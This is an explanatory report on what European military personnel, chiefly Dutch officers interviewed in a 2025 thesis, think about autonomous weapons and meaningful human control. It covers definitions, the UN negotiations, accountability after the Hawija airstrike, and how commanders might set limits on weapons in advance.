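# What European military personnel think about autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

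## Autonomous weapons, human control and the European soldiers who have been asked

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and the main dispute is over how much control people must keep over them. Campaigners and many governments want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep enough understanding of a weapon, influence over it and responsibility for its use of force, but there is no settled answer on how much is enough.

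Soldiers would have to work under any rule on human control of autonomous weapons. A small body of research, made up of surveys, interviews and one experiment, records what members of European armed forces think. This evidence is limited because most of the studies are small, most of their samples don't represent any army as a whole, and several are student theses.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

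Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, that no definition has general support. The wording above expresses what the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use some version of it. This view classifies a weapon only by what it can do after someone switches it on. A weapon can count as autonomous even if it contains no artificial intelligence and a supervisor is standing by to stop it. Missile interceptors and landmines both qualify, so armed forces have owned autonomous weapons in this sense for decades.

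Other definitions require much more of a system before it counts as autonomous. British doctrine from 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the Ministry of Defence to state a page later that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition served a political aim. Doctrine from 2022 softened it.

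The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which worked on the subject until September 2026, settled on wording close to the American definition but added that the weapon must be able to attack in a way that kills people. Lundgren and Wood object that this rules out very little, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. The word "lethal" had divided the group for a decade. China, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among the delegations that wanted to keep it because it was in the group's mandate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Under an earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still counted as autonomous if a person had set its target parameters beforehand.

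Even under one definition, the term "autonomous weapon" covers very different machines. One is a warship's close-in defence gun, which tracks an incoming missile by radar, calculates where to aim, and fires. The crew switch it to automatic because a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds, which leaves them no time to do anything else. The gun shoots at fast objects heading for the ship, usually over open water, and the crew are close by and can switch it off.

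An army unit might launch a drone to hunt vehicles on land. The drone circles for perhaps an hour over ground its operators cannot see, compares its camera images with stored images of tanks and trucks, and dives when it finds a match. In that hour, a column of refugees may turn onto the road, or a tank crew may surrender. The operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, a problem Anews describes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

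Both machines are autonomous weapons under the standard view. An officer who is content with the gun may still object to the drone, and two officers who give opposite answers about "autonomous weapons" may have had different machines in mind. Navies have long used the gun, but Creutz considers it unclear whether anyone has yet used a fully autonomous weapon to kill people on the battlefield. One disputed case she mentions is the alleged use of a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020. Many soldiers who give a view on the drone are therefore probably judging something they have never operated.

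### In, on and out of the loop

Military people and diplomats usually sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack once the weapon is active. Under the standard definition, only the last two kinds are autonomous, because a weapon with a human in the loop needs a further human act before it fires.

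The labels are less clear-cut than they sound. The ship's gun has a human on the loop, but someone with seven seconds to act can do little more than trust it or switch it off. The drone has a human on the loop only while its radio link works. If the enemy jams the link mid-flight, the human is out of the loop. Among the benefits claimed by states that develop these weapons, Creutz lists the ability to keep working when jamming or difficult terrain cuts communication.

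A larger gap in this vocabulary is that it describes only the moment of attack. People can also control a weapon before activating it, by setting the targets, area, time and conditions within which it may attack. A commander might restrict the drone to attacking tanks within a ten-kilometre square of front line for forty minutes, and then have no way of calling it back. Much of the argument is about whether that amounts to human control. Some European military personnel say a person must judge each attack, some say limits set in advance can be enough, and others say war against a capable enemy requires more autonomy than either of those positions would comfortably allow.

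### The legal duties and the targeting cycle

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to autonomous weapons. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. Its rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Those who plan an attack must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

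These duties are fairly easy to meet for the ship's gun, because a sea-skimming missile is hard to mistake for anything else and few civilians are near. They are harder to meet for the drone, because recognising a truck is only the simple part of its task. If the truck carries ammunition and is parked beside a block of flats, whether an attack would be proportionate depends on who is in the flats and how much destroying the ammunition would help the commander's plan. The drone may have no information about either. A person who judges each attack can weigh these things at the time, but someone who sets limits in advance has to weigh them for every truck the drone might find in the next hour.

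Opinions differ on whether machines can carry out such duties. Creutz reports that some governments and commentators claim machines could follow the rules better than people do. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments involved, and the ICRC warns that the rules protecting civilians are hard to obey when a weapon's effects are hard to predict and limit, Anews reports.

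Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges a state to check, before a new weapon reaches its troops, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. This weapon review covers the weapon and its normal uses, and it does not replace the legal check on each attack. Software that keeps learning in the field would be particularly hard to review. Lundgren and Wood think nobody could adequately test and verify a weapon that alters its own program while in use.

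Armed forces check the legality of attacks during the targeting cycle, the procedure by which they find, choose and attack a target and then assess the result. NATO's version has six phases, which start from the commander's objectives, move through developing targets and matching weapons to them, and end with the decision, the attack and the assessment. For a planned attack, this may take days and involve intelligence staff, lawyers and several levels of command. People who know this procedure from the inside can reasonably find the talk of loops too narrow, since so many human decisions come before the last one. A critic can reply that none of those earlier decisions helps if the situation changes after launch.

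### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into the debate in 2013 from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. The wording was shrewd because hardly any government wants to defend weapons under no human control, and once everyone accepts that some control is necessary, the debate is about what makes it meaningful.

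Article 36 has continued to press for detail. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025), it treated the expert group's draft as a chance to bring policies closer together before treaty negotiations. In *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots called the user's functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control, which bears directly on soldiers. It also argued that without such control, nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon.

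States have moved away from the word "meaningful". In September 2025 delegations debated the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The summer 2026 draft required "human judgement and control" and listed four practical measures for it. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) welcomed these measures, along with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In the final week of talks, a few delegations pushed through changes. Austria's representative complained of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes", according to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

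The surviving text requires human judgement and control, but governments interpret it differently. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. Türkiye stated, in another United Nations transcript, its understanding that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Austria insists that humans must always remain in control.

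Agreement on the content is so hard because any precise definition decides which weapons a state may keep or buy. A rule that a person must approve every attack would forbid the ship's gun in its automatic mode, which few navies would give up. A rule that could be met by setting limits in advance would permit the gun, and probably also the drone, the weapon that worries campaigners most. Governments with opposed plans can sign the same text if its definition is vague.

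### Where international law stands

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states declared a "need for urgent action" to regulate them. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists Finland, Sweden, Germany and France among them, but not the Netherlands, Estonia or Britain. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with elements for a possible instrument but no decision on whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states voted for negotiations in the UN General Assembly. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The decision then lay with the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty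 that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), and around 100 states supported binding rules, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. When the conference ended on 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

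The rules European soldiers follow on autonomous weapons will therefore still come mostly from national policy. Each defence ministry decides how much control its forces must keep, within the limits set by existing law.

### Why soldiers' views matter

Soldiers would apply any rules on autonomous weapons, and the debate about those rules rests partly on factual assumptions about soldiers. If control depends on a user's functional understanding of a weapon, it matters whether crews think they have that understanding or could get it from their training. Control may also depend on a supervisor who can stop an attack, in which case it matters whether supervisors believe they would do so in time.

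Both sides also appeal to professional judgement. According to Creutz, states that develop autonomous weapons argue that the weapons can save soldiers' lives and free up manpower. In September 2026 the British delegation told the other parties that future talks must draw on "legal, military and technical expertise". Campaigners present human control as something responsible soldiers want too. These are partly claims about what soldiers think, which research can test.

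Even broad agreement among soldiers cannot settle whether a weapon is lawful or right. Their own interests also matter, since a weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger appeals to them, while an officer who would be held responsible for its mistakes has a reason to distrust it. Interests and experience also vary by role. A serving soldier may have to use the weapon, and a military lawyer may have to advise on it. A ministry official has a policy to defend, a retired officer speaks more freely but from older experience, and an industry employee may have something to sell. Press reports and panel discussions tend to group all of these people together as "the military".

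### The studies of European personnel

The main studies come from four countries. Their methods differ enough that their results do not simply add up.

| Country | Method | Respondents | What the method can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Experiment | Defence personnel | Whether people judge the same attack differently when a machine decides |
| Netherlands | Interviews | Defence personnel | How people reason about control, without showing how common each view is |
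| Sweden | Cadet study | Cadets | What future officers think before they have much experience of command |
| Finland | Surveys | Military personnel | How many respondents accept a given use; valid for the wider force only if the sample resembles it |
| Estonia | Interviews and focus groups | Military personnel | How people explain and defend their views, alone and in front of colleagues |

The experiment is the best method here for finding a cause. If respondents differ only in whether they read about a human or a machine making the decision, that probably explains any difference in their judgements. But it only measures reactions to a written scenario. Interviews and focus groups bring out reasons that a questionnaire would not have listed, but in a focus group a lieutenant may be reluctant to contradict a colonel.

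The countries also differ. Finland and Estonia border Russia and rely heavily on conscripts and reservists, while the Dutch forces have consisted of professionals since the 1990s. A Finnish reservist, who would be defending home ground, might think about autonomy differently from a Dutch professional who has served on missions abroad. With so few studies in each country, though, nobody can tell whether a gap between Dutch and Estonian answers comes from the country, the method or the rank of the participants. The date of a study also matters. Creutz describes the war in Ukraine as a testing laboratory for military technology in which human oversight of some weapons is shrinking, and soldiers who answered before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 had seen none of that.

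## The view that a person must judge each attack

The strictest view among European military personnel is that a weapon may attack only after a person has judged that particular attack. This is known as having a human in the loop. The fullest account of the reasoning behind this view is Kjell Schipper's *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University that draws on eleven interviews about autonomous weapons in the Royal Netherlands Army.

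### Schipper's eleven interviews

Schipper gathered the material in April and May 2025. The sample consists of two policymakers from the Ministry of Defence, two legal advisers, four operational commanders who work on innovation or introducing autonomy, two military AI specialists, and a Ukrainian drone commander whose views come from a related study. Several had more than one job. One was a captain who also builds AI models, and another combined legal work with operational duties at a drone battalion.

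Schipper chose the interviewees for their expertise, so the sample can't show how many Dutch soldiers hold any given view. It includes no ordinary infantry soldiers. The four commanders all work on bringing new technology into the army and presumably want it to succeed, which makes the doubts in the interviews more interesting than doubts from people with no such stake.

Schipper often identifies a speaker only as a respondent or an interviewee, so the reader can't tell how many different people are quoted and can't always tell a serving soldier from a ministry official. A few speakers don't match the list, including a former officer who now works in the drone industry and an expert from TNO, a Dutch research organisation.

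The purpose of the thesis also shaped the answers. Schipper wanted to test a framework from Verdiesen's *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which arranges the checks on a weapon by time (before, during and after use) and by level, from the technology up to law and policy. The published questions cover how people can keep control and what meaningful human control means to the interviewee. None of them covers whether a person must approve every attack, so a reader has to infer that view from other answers. Schipper admits that a personal commitment to accountability and human oversight influenced the choice of excerpts. The army had no such weapons in regular use, so interviewees were mostly describing what they expected.

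With those limits, the interviews are good evidence of how well-informed people reason about the subject and where their reasoning runs into trouble.

### Proportionality and unnecessary suffering

A legal adviser told Schipper that when staff match a weapon to a target in the targeting cycle, they compare the options down to the angle at which a bomb arrives and whether its fuse has a delay, and estimate the collateral damage for each. They then have to decide whether the expected military benefit justifies that damage.

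Several interviewees think that only a person can judge an attack. One said he would accept more collateral damage to eliminate a very important target than a minor one, and that how much more depends on the surroundings, the timing and his own experience. He said a device "simply cannot" assess that. Another gave the example of the ban on unnecessary suffering. People can argue for a long time about what "unnecessary" means, and he thought asking an AI system would get nowhere.

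An officer added that although the law lets him kill an enemy soldier, arrest is also an option because the enemy "remains a human being". A machine built to attack every lawful target would not allow for arrest.

These are good reasons for having a person make the proportionality judgement, but weaker reasons for making it attack by attack. A policy expert said the process can take weeks or even months for a planned strike. When soldiers walk into an ambush, people at a much lower level decide within moments and with far less information. The careful weighing that interviewees contrast with the machine mostly happens in planned strikes, and an operator who has a few seconds to approve a drone's choice of target is closer to the soldier in the ambush. Others in the same sample would have the commander do the weighing beforehand, by setting limits on what the weapon may attack.

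Schipper similarly concludes that a person's authority to intervene can be nominal when time is short or the radio link is poor, and that operators who can't see how uncertain the system is risk becoming "passive authorisers". A person would then still approve each attack, but would rely on the machine's assessment instead of making their own. A defender of the strict view would therefore need to specify how much time and information the person must have, which none of the quoted interviewees does.

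### Machines that find patterns

The technical part of the case comes mainly from a military programmer, who told Schipper that current AI systems are "non-causal", meaning that they find correlations in data but are poor at working out what causes what. His example was someone carrying aluminium foil. An experienced soldier might infer that an enemy is hiding behind it, though the person could equally be a civilian. The programmer thought that only a well-trained person who had met such a situation before could judge it correctly. He added that even buying groceries takes a great deal of practical reasoning that people find very hard to pass on to a machine.

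Other interviewees described what goes wrong when a system relies on correlation. A neural network learns to recognise vehicles from thousands of labelled images. If the vehicle in those images always stands in a forest, the network learns to rely on the trees and may fail to recognise the same vehicle in a city. Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one is worse. One interviewee didn't want to be the technician who discovers that a system mistook a school bus for a certain model of tank because they have the same headlights.

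War makes this harder because AI systems learn from historical data, whereas "the whole point of combat is to do the unexpected", according to an expert on AI in land warfare. Dutch developers try to broaden that data with artificial images of vehicles in fog, in rain, at night and under camouflage. They can also require at least five observations from different angles before the system accepts an identification, which removes many false alarms. But nobody can test for something unexpected, such as a new tank with an unknown number of road wheels. One interviewee said the army didn't even have enough data to train a system fully and then test it on a range of unfamiliar material.

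Soldiers share some of these weaknesses. For the programmer, the ideal person to judge the aluminium foil was someone who had already experienced a similar scenario, so people also depend on what they have seen before. They probably cope better with novelty, but the interviews don't measure how much better. Soldiers learn to identify enemy vehicles by studying pictures, counting road wheels and looking at the barrel, and one interviewee complained that nobody measures how well they do it. Without their error rate, there is no way to tell whether a given machine is worse than the soldier it would replace.

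The plainest demand for a human in the loop in Schipper's thesis has the same problem. The respondent argued that a person must stay in the loop because the system can't identify targets well enough, but added that sometimes humans can't either. A second check can still help if people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Schipper's interviews can't establish whether they do, but an experiment could.

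### Lawful conduct as professional identity

Some interviewees based their view on what it means to be a soldier. A commander said that nobody in the army questions the duty to distinguish legitimate targets, and that soldiers obey it as an order but also feel it is part of who they are. Another respondent said that Russia has no respect for the law of war, and that if the Netherlands fights in the same way, it gives up what it was fighting for.

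Dutch officers probably do feel this, although they were also presenting their profession to a civilian researcher. But commitment to the law is different from commitment to human approval. A soldier who cares about sparing civilians would have reason to prefer a machine that spared more of them. Professional identity therefore supports the strict view only if machines judge worse than people.

A military lawyer who specialises in drone warfare was also less confident about character. Referring to an attack on the Ukrainian city of Sumy, the lawyer said that any human being is capable of such acts and that the Dutch "are not morally superior". In the lawyer's view, soldiers keep thinking when times get bad because they know they will have to answer for what they do.

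### The Dutch accountability chain

Dutch soldiers answer for their use of force through a fixed procedure. After every engagement, the commander writes an after-action report from brief notes made at the time. Sometimes a battle damage assessment follows hours or days later, based on a return visit to the site or on drone or satellite images. The assessment can contradict the first report, for example when supposed Taliban fighters turn out to have been civilians.

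An officer of the Koninklijke Marechaussee, the Dutch military police, accompanies the mission and forwards all reports of weapons use to the Public Prosecution Service. The ministry can investigate an attack itself, but it must stop if prosecutors suspect a crime and open their own investigation. The ministry may find that civilians died although the target was legitimate and everyone followed procedure, in which case the attack was lawful and any compensation is voluntary. Or it may find that the attack should never have happened because someone misidentified the target or the intelligence was wrong, which can lead to policy changes. Deliberate attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks go to the prosecutors.

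The procedure requires a person whom investigators can question and a court can punish, and one interviewee thought it would therefore fail for autonomous weapons. He argued that criminal law is fundamentally about retribution, so someone who does wrong on purpose has to suffer for it. A company can pay a fine, but neither a company nor an AI system can feel pain. "With an autonomous system, you cannot exact retribution," he said, and he called this a sticking point. He imagined a Patriot air defence system shooting down an airliner such as MH17 instead of an enemy. A court could order the state to pay reparations, but nobody would be punished, not even whoever was responsible for the programming.

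Another interviewee said the programmers, their company, or the commander who deployed the weapon could be to blame. Since one weapon may run software from several companies, investigators might not even be able to tell which part had failed.

The retribution argument is weaker than it seems. Nobody wants to punish a rifle either, so the argument holds only if no person behind an autonomous weapon deserves punishment. A commander who sends an unsuitable weapon into a town has made a decision that prosecutors can examine. Schipper quotes 2021 advice from two Dutch advisory councils that names developers, commanders and operators among the people who could be criminally liable.

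Accountability is difficult when nobody could have foreseen the harm. One expert told Schipper that it makes no sense to hold people accountable for something they had no way of knowing would happen. This is a serious objection to unpredictable weapons, but it applies whether or not a person approves each attack. Someone who approves an attack because the screen shows a tank, and cannot tell that it is a school bus, isn't obviously more blameworthy than a commander who launched an autonomous weapon. Under the existing procedure, too, nobody often faces consequences for the harm, such as when a lawful attack kills civilians. A fair comparison would judge autonomous weapons against that record, which for the Netherlands includes the Hawija airstrike.

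### What happened at Hawija

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. People selected the target, approved the attack and flew the aircraft. At least 70 civilians died, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), in which the minister maintains that the strike was lawful. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, puts the number at 85 or more. According to NL Times, an independent commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager found that the Dutch military knew the explosives at the site could cause significant civilian casualties and went ahead.

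At the time of the Hawija airstrike, a Dutch officer known as the "red card holder" had the power to veto attacks. But the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target, could not verify what the Americans gave them, and had no military lawyer there to advise, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The United States and its closest intelligence partners chose targets, and other coalition members bombed them on trust. The strike would have met any rule that a person must approve each attack, even though the person with the veto didn't have the means to judge it independently.

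The reporting of the strike also failed. The Dutch detachment commander filled in the after-action report the next morning. People involved already suspected civilian deaths, but he ticked "no" for suspected civilian harm because he had seen no "hard evidence". As a result, other checks did not start, according to Just Security. One of Schipper's interviewees asked why the report had recorded "none" and not "unknown". Another said soldiers may feel that reporting truthfully means turning in a comrade.

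Prosecutors looked into the facts in November 2017, more than two years later. Their material included the after-action report and the American damage assessment, according to *Antwoorden op feitelijke vragen over de Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025), the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's answers to parliament. The public learned of Dutch responsibility only after journalists had spent four years establishing it.

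A Dutch F-16 had also filmed the site the morning after the attack, but the Netherlands Ministry of Defence told the Sorgdrager commission that newer recordings had overwritten the footage. In March 2025, two months after the commission published its report, the ministry announced that it had found the footage in the mission archives at Leeuwarden and Volkel, where it had been throughout the inquiry. The ministry told parliament that a further commission had found no sign that anyone withheld the footage deliberately, and had pointed to misunderstandings, staff changes and the passage of time, among other things.

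As at Hawija, the Dutch air force was acting on American intelligence when it hit a building at the University of Mosul in 2016 and killed seven civilians, one of them a child. The ministry opened its investigation in March 2023, after Dutch media had reported on the strike, according to Just Security.

These were air force operations, whereas Schipper studied the army. And a procedure that fails with human decision-makers could fail more often with machines. Still, anyone who argues that human approval secures accountability has to explain why accountability took so long in these operations.

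### Better records than memory

The military programmer's reply to the accountability argument counts against the strict view. He was describing rule-based systems, which follow instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Such rules suit the army because soldiers already learn set reactions to set situations. Investigators can also look up which condition triggered an action and compare it with the images from the time, which he thought "even more ethical" than current human practice. A soldier who fires on the wrong vehicle can only say that he took it for an enemy, and often no camera recorded what he saw. Another interviewee noted that human memory is selective, particularly when punishment is possible.

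With a full set of logs, investigators could replay the mission in a simulation. Loyalty to comrades would not distort the logs, which is important after the Hawija airstrike.

The reply has limits, some of which the interviewees raised themselves. Programmers of a rule-based system must foresee every dilemma, and an enemy who works out the rules can deliberately trigger them. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives onto a target and explodes, destroys its log in the explosion, so the data is lost unless it has already been transmitted. One suggestion was to have a second drone watch the attack.

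A more basic problem is that the rules apply only after something has recognised the target. Interviewees wanted neural networks to recognise objects in images and fixed rules to decide whether to fire. If the rule is to fire at a recognition score above 97 per cent and the network gives a school bus 98, the log will show the score and that the weapon fired, but not why the score was so high. Nobody can fully reconstruct how a neural network reached its result, which also makes weapon reviews harder. The record therefore documents the decision to fire better than it documents the identification, where a fatal mistake is most likely to begin.

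Even good records are useful only if someone looks at them. The footage of Hawija survived in archives for almost ten years, but the ministry failed to find it.

### Not yet, or never

Schipper's interviewees mostly argue that machines can't yet judge well enough to attack without human approval, not that they never should, however well they judge. A technical specialist said that the army can't place the responsibility for lethal force with autonomous systems, "at least not yet". A legal policymaker thought weapons that depend heavily on data were unlikely to be usable "until we deem the data good enough". Even on accountability, one respondent said that there is no way to enforce it on autonomous systems "yet".

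Some of the claims about what machines can't do sound more absolute than others. One interviewee said that a device "simply cannot" weigh collateral damage, without allowing for the technology to improve, and the programmer predicted that AI would never be better than the average human. But the programmer's reason was that AI can't yet reason about causes. If that changed, he would have to find another reason or drop the prediction. These are still claims about ability, and they date from the spring of 2025.

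The retribution argument is different, because even a machine that never misidentified a target would be unable to suffer for a wrong. It comes closest to a reason for never letting a machine judge an attack, although it applies only where no person is to blame. The officer's remark that an enemy remains a human being could lead to another such reason, that a person's death should always be another person's decision. But he used the remark only to explain why he might arrest someone he was allowed to kill.

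People who say "not yet" should explain what would change their minds, but no one does so in the interviews. One interviewee wondered whether a system might fire at a recognition score of 97 per cent, or only at 99, and said that setting the threshold was the hardest part.

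## The view that a commander can exercise control by setting limits in advance

Some of the people Schipper interviewed favour control in advance, in which a commander judges what limits to place on the weapon's attacks before activating it. On this view, a person controls every attack, even though nobody approves each one individually.

A technical officer working on innovation in the Dutch army told Schipper that autonomy means giving a system a task and some freedom to decide within it. The officer considered it crucial that a human decides beforehand how much freedom the system gets. Two Dutch advisory councils had included a similar idea in their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon. They defined it as a weapon that attacks targets matching predefined criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun.

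The most detailed descriptions of the method come from a former officer who now works in the drone industry and a former commander who also works in industry, who may be the same person. They have military experience, but they may also have a commercial interest in the method.

### From the first decision to the attack

For example, a commander may want to stop tanks from reaching a stretch of front and have a few loitering drones that can search for them. The commander first asks whether the job needs autonomy and whether autonomy suits the place. If the radio link is good and operators have time to fly each drone, the commander has little reason to let the drones choose their own targets. A military expert told Schipper that commanders are obliged to make this assessment themselves because they have the training and know the system.

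If the answer is yes, the commander sets the limits. The former officer in the drone industry listed an area where the weapon may attack, a time period, and the kinds of target it may choose. The limits can also require the drone to report before it attacks, or even to wait for a person's approval. He called the result "a sort of ring of obligations". Requiring approval puts a human back in the loop, so the same method can produce strict or loose control.

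The commander also has to check that the system works in that setting. As part of a risk analysis, one interviewee who configures such systems asks whether the developers trained and validated the algorithm to tell these types of target apart in this context. The weapon review should provide some of the answer. An expert from TNO said that a review must define when and how troops may use a weapon. The commander's limits should fall within those conditions, which the Dutch army had not yet settled.

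A software update can undo this check. One interviewee warned that an updated system may effectively be a completely different, untested one. Others said it was still under discussion whether updates should always go back to the review committee or whether legal advisers posted with the units could review them quickly on the spot. Schipper found no formal rule on what triggers a new review.

The commander activates the drones only after this. If a drone finds something it can't identify with enough confidence, it holds fire. The former commander in industry said that, if there is a connection, the drone could then refer the case to a person, who would order the attack or leave it. A person would still judge the doubtful cases one by one, so the disagreement with the strict view is mostly about targets the drone identifies with high confidence.

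Supporters of control in advance can point out that armed forces already accept something similar. Just Security describes a fighter pilot who relies entirely on sensors and has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, and it still counts this as meaningful human control. But the pilot has picked out one particular aircraft, while the commander with the drones has picked out tanks in general and doesn't know which ones the drones will find.

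### Stricter rules as autonomy and complexity rise

A legal policymaker told Schipper that a weapon becomes more dangerous as both its autonomy and the complexity of the operational setting increase, and that the limits on its use should become stricter to match.

He gave the Goalkeeper, a close-in gun that defends ships against missiles, as an easy case. It scores high on autonomy, but he thought it could reasonably operate by itself because there are few civilians at sea and little else for it to hit. The rating depends on the setting as well as the gun, so the same Goalkeeper in a busy harbour would score much higher on the second axis, and its crew would need tighter rules.

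The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can be about as automatic as the Goalkeeper, but it may stand near a city, under busy airline routes. The policymaker wanted closer human supervision there. He said there were plenty of examples of a Patriot suddenly targeting a commercial Boeing, though Schipper, who quotes him, doesn't name a case. The Patriot's best-known errors brought down a British and an American military aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they still support his point that this kind of weapon is harder to trust in a crowded sky.

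His third case was a front line like those in Ukraine, where he said some areas have no civilians left. He put the chance of a civilian being present at 0.001 per cent. In that case he didn't mind that the system couldn't recognise a civilian, and said it could "just do its job". A strike drone could have a lot of autonomy there because the setting is simple.

I doubt that the setting is as simple as he suggests.

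Someone has to confirm that the civilians have left and keep checking that none have returned. The law also forbids attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a front line without civilians still has plenty of both. The Goalkeeper gun avoids this problem because an incoming missile has nobody on board. A measure of complexity that counts only civilians would wrongly rate the drone's task as nearly as easy as the gun's.

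The diagram also ranks cases without setting a limit on what is acceptable. A legal policymaker raised this worry about drones that fly the last mile to a target by themselves. He expected the next manufacturer to offer two miles and the one after that three, and asked at what point this would no longer be acceptable. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini set a limit in work that Schipper summarises. They reject any weapon that attacks with nobody able to intervene, and they allow supervised autonomy only in rare, internationally agreed exceptions, for structured settings and attacks on objects. Their rule could allow the ship's gun, but it would exclude the drone once it is out of radio contact, even over empty ground.

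### What a threshold of 97 or 99 per cent allows

Limiting a drone to tanks means choosing the confidence score at which its recognition software will classify something as a tank. One of Schipper's interviewees found it very hard to choose between 97 and 99 per cent. Another said that 0.95 sounds high and is certainly better than 0.6, but wondered what the score actually means.

It doesn't tell you what share of attacks will be wrong, because that also depends on how many civilian vehicles the drones come across. Suppose they meet M military and C civilian vehicles, and attack everything that scores above the threshold. If a share t of the military vehicles and a share f of the civilian ones score that high, the wrong share of all attacks is:

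C × f / (C × f + M × t)

The following figures are invented for illustration. At a threshold of 97 per cent, the drones attack 90 per cent of the military vehicles they see and 3 per cent of the civilian ones. At 99 per cent, they attack 70 per cent of the military vehicles and 1 per cent of the civilian ones. The drones meet 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles on a busy road, and 100 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle on an emptied front line.

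| Setting | Threshold | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Wrong share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road | 97% | 90 | 27 | 23% |
| Busy road | 99% | 70 | 9 | 11% |
| Emptied front line | 97% | 90 | 0.03 | 0.03% |
| Emptied front line | 99% | 70 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

With a threshold of 97 per cent, nearly a quarter of the attacks on the busy road hit civilian vehicles, not the three in a hundred one might expect. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent spares 18 civilian vehicles and lets 20 more military ones through. Moving the same drones to the front line makes far more difference. There, with the threshold still at 97 per cent, they would hit one civilian vehicle in about 33 such operations.

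This supports the policymaker's idea that how much freedom a weapon gets should depend on the setting. It also means that no single threshold is safe everywhere, so a ministry can't set one and leave commanders to apply it.

Developers can estimate t and f with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the software is right and wrong about targets and non-targets. One interviewee wanted the false positives in that table as close to zero as possible. But the table only covers the test images, and the software may do worse on a road that looks different. Mistakes also tend to cluster. If one common model of lorry resembles a military one, it could account for most of the 27 civilian vehicles, and every drone running the same software would repeat the error.

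### Control across the whole targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof offers a broader defence of decisions made before an attack. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned her research into how increasingly autonomous technology affects military decision-making, according to the author's note in *“Autonomous Weapons” and Human Control through the Lens of Military Targeting* (2018). In a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice.

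Ekelhof bases her argument on what armed forces actually do. In her example of an F-16 attack, as Schipper recounts it, different people judge whether the target is valid, whether the attack is lawful and whether the expected harm is proportionate, often well before the attack. Control therefore belongs to the organisation as a whole, and someone who looks only at the pilot pressing the button will miss most of it. She concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

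Others have taken similar positions. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that even the earliest version of meaningful human control, by Richard Moyes of Article 36, did not require physical control over the weapon. It treats human control as all the structures people create to manage war. *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, a legal thesis from the University of Amsterdam, starts from the field commander and examines how existing targeting frameworks can keep attacks by autonomous weapons within the law.

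Ekelhof's example makes it hard to insist that only the last decision counts, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a commander can control an autonomous drone by setting limits in advance. In a planned F-16 strike, the earlier decisions concern a particular building or vehicle that analysts have studied and lawyers have discussed. A commander who sends out drones to find tanks has approved only a type of target. Staff can't estimate the collateral damage around a tank that nobody has found yet, unless they assume the worst for the whole area.

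Spreading control over many people can also leave none of them with enough of it. At Hawija, the Dutch officer who held the veto was poorly informed, even though the process involved many human decisions. Judging whether a distributed process amounts to control requires knowing what each person in it knew.

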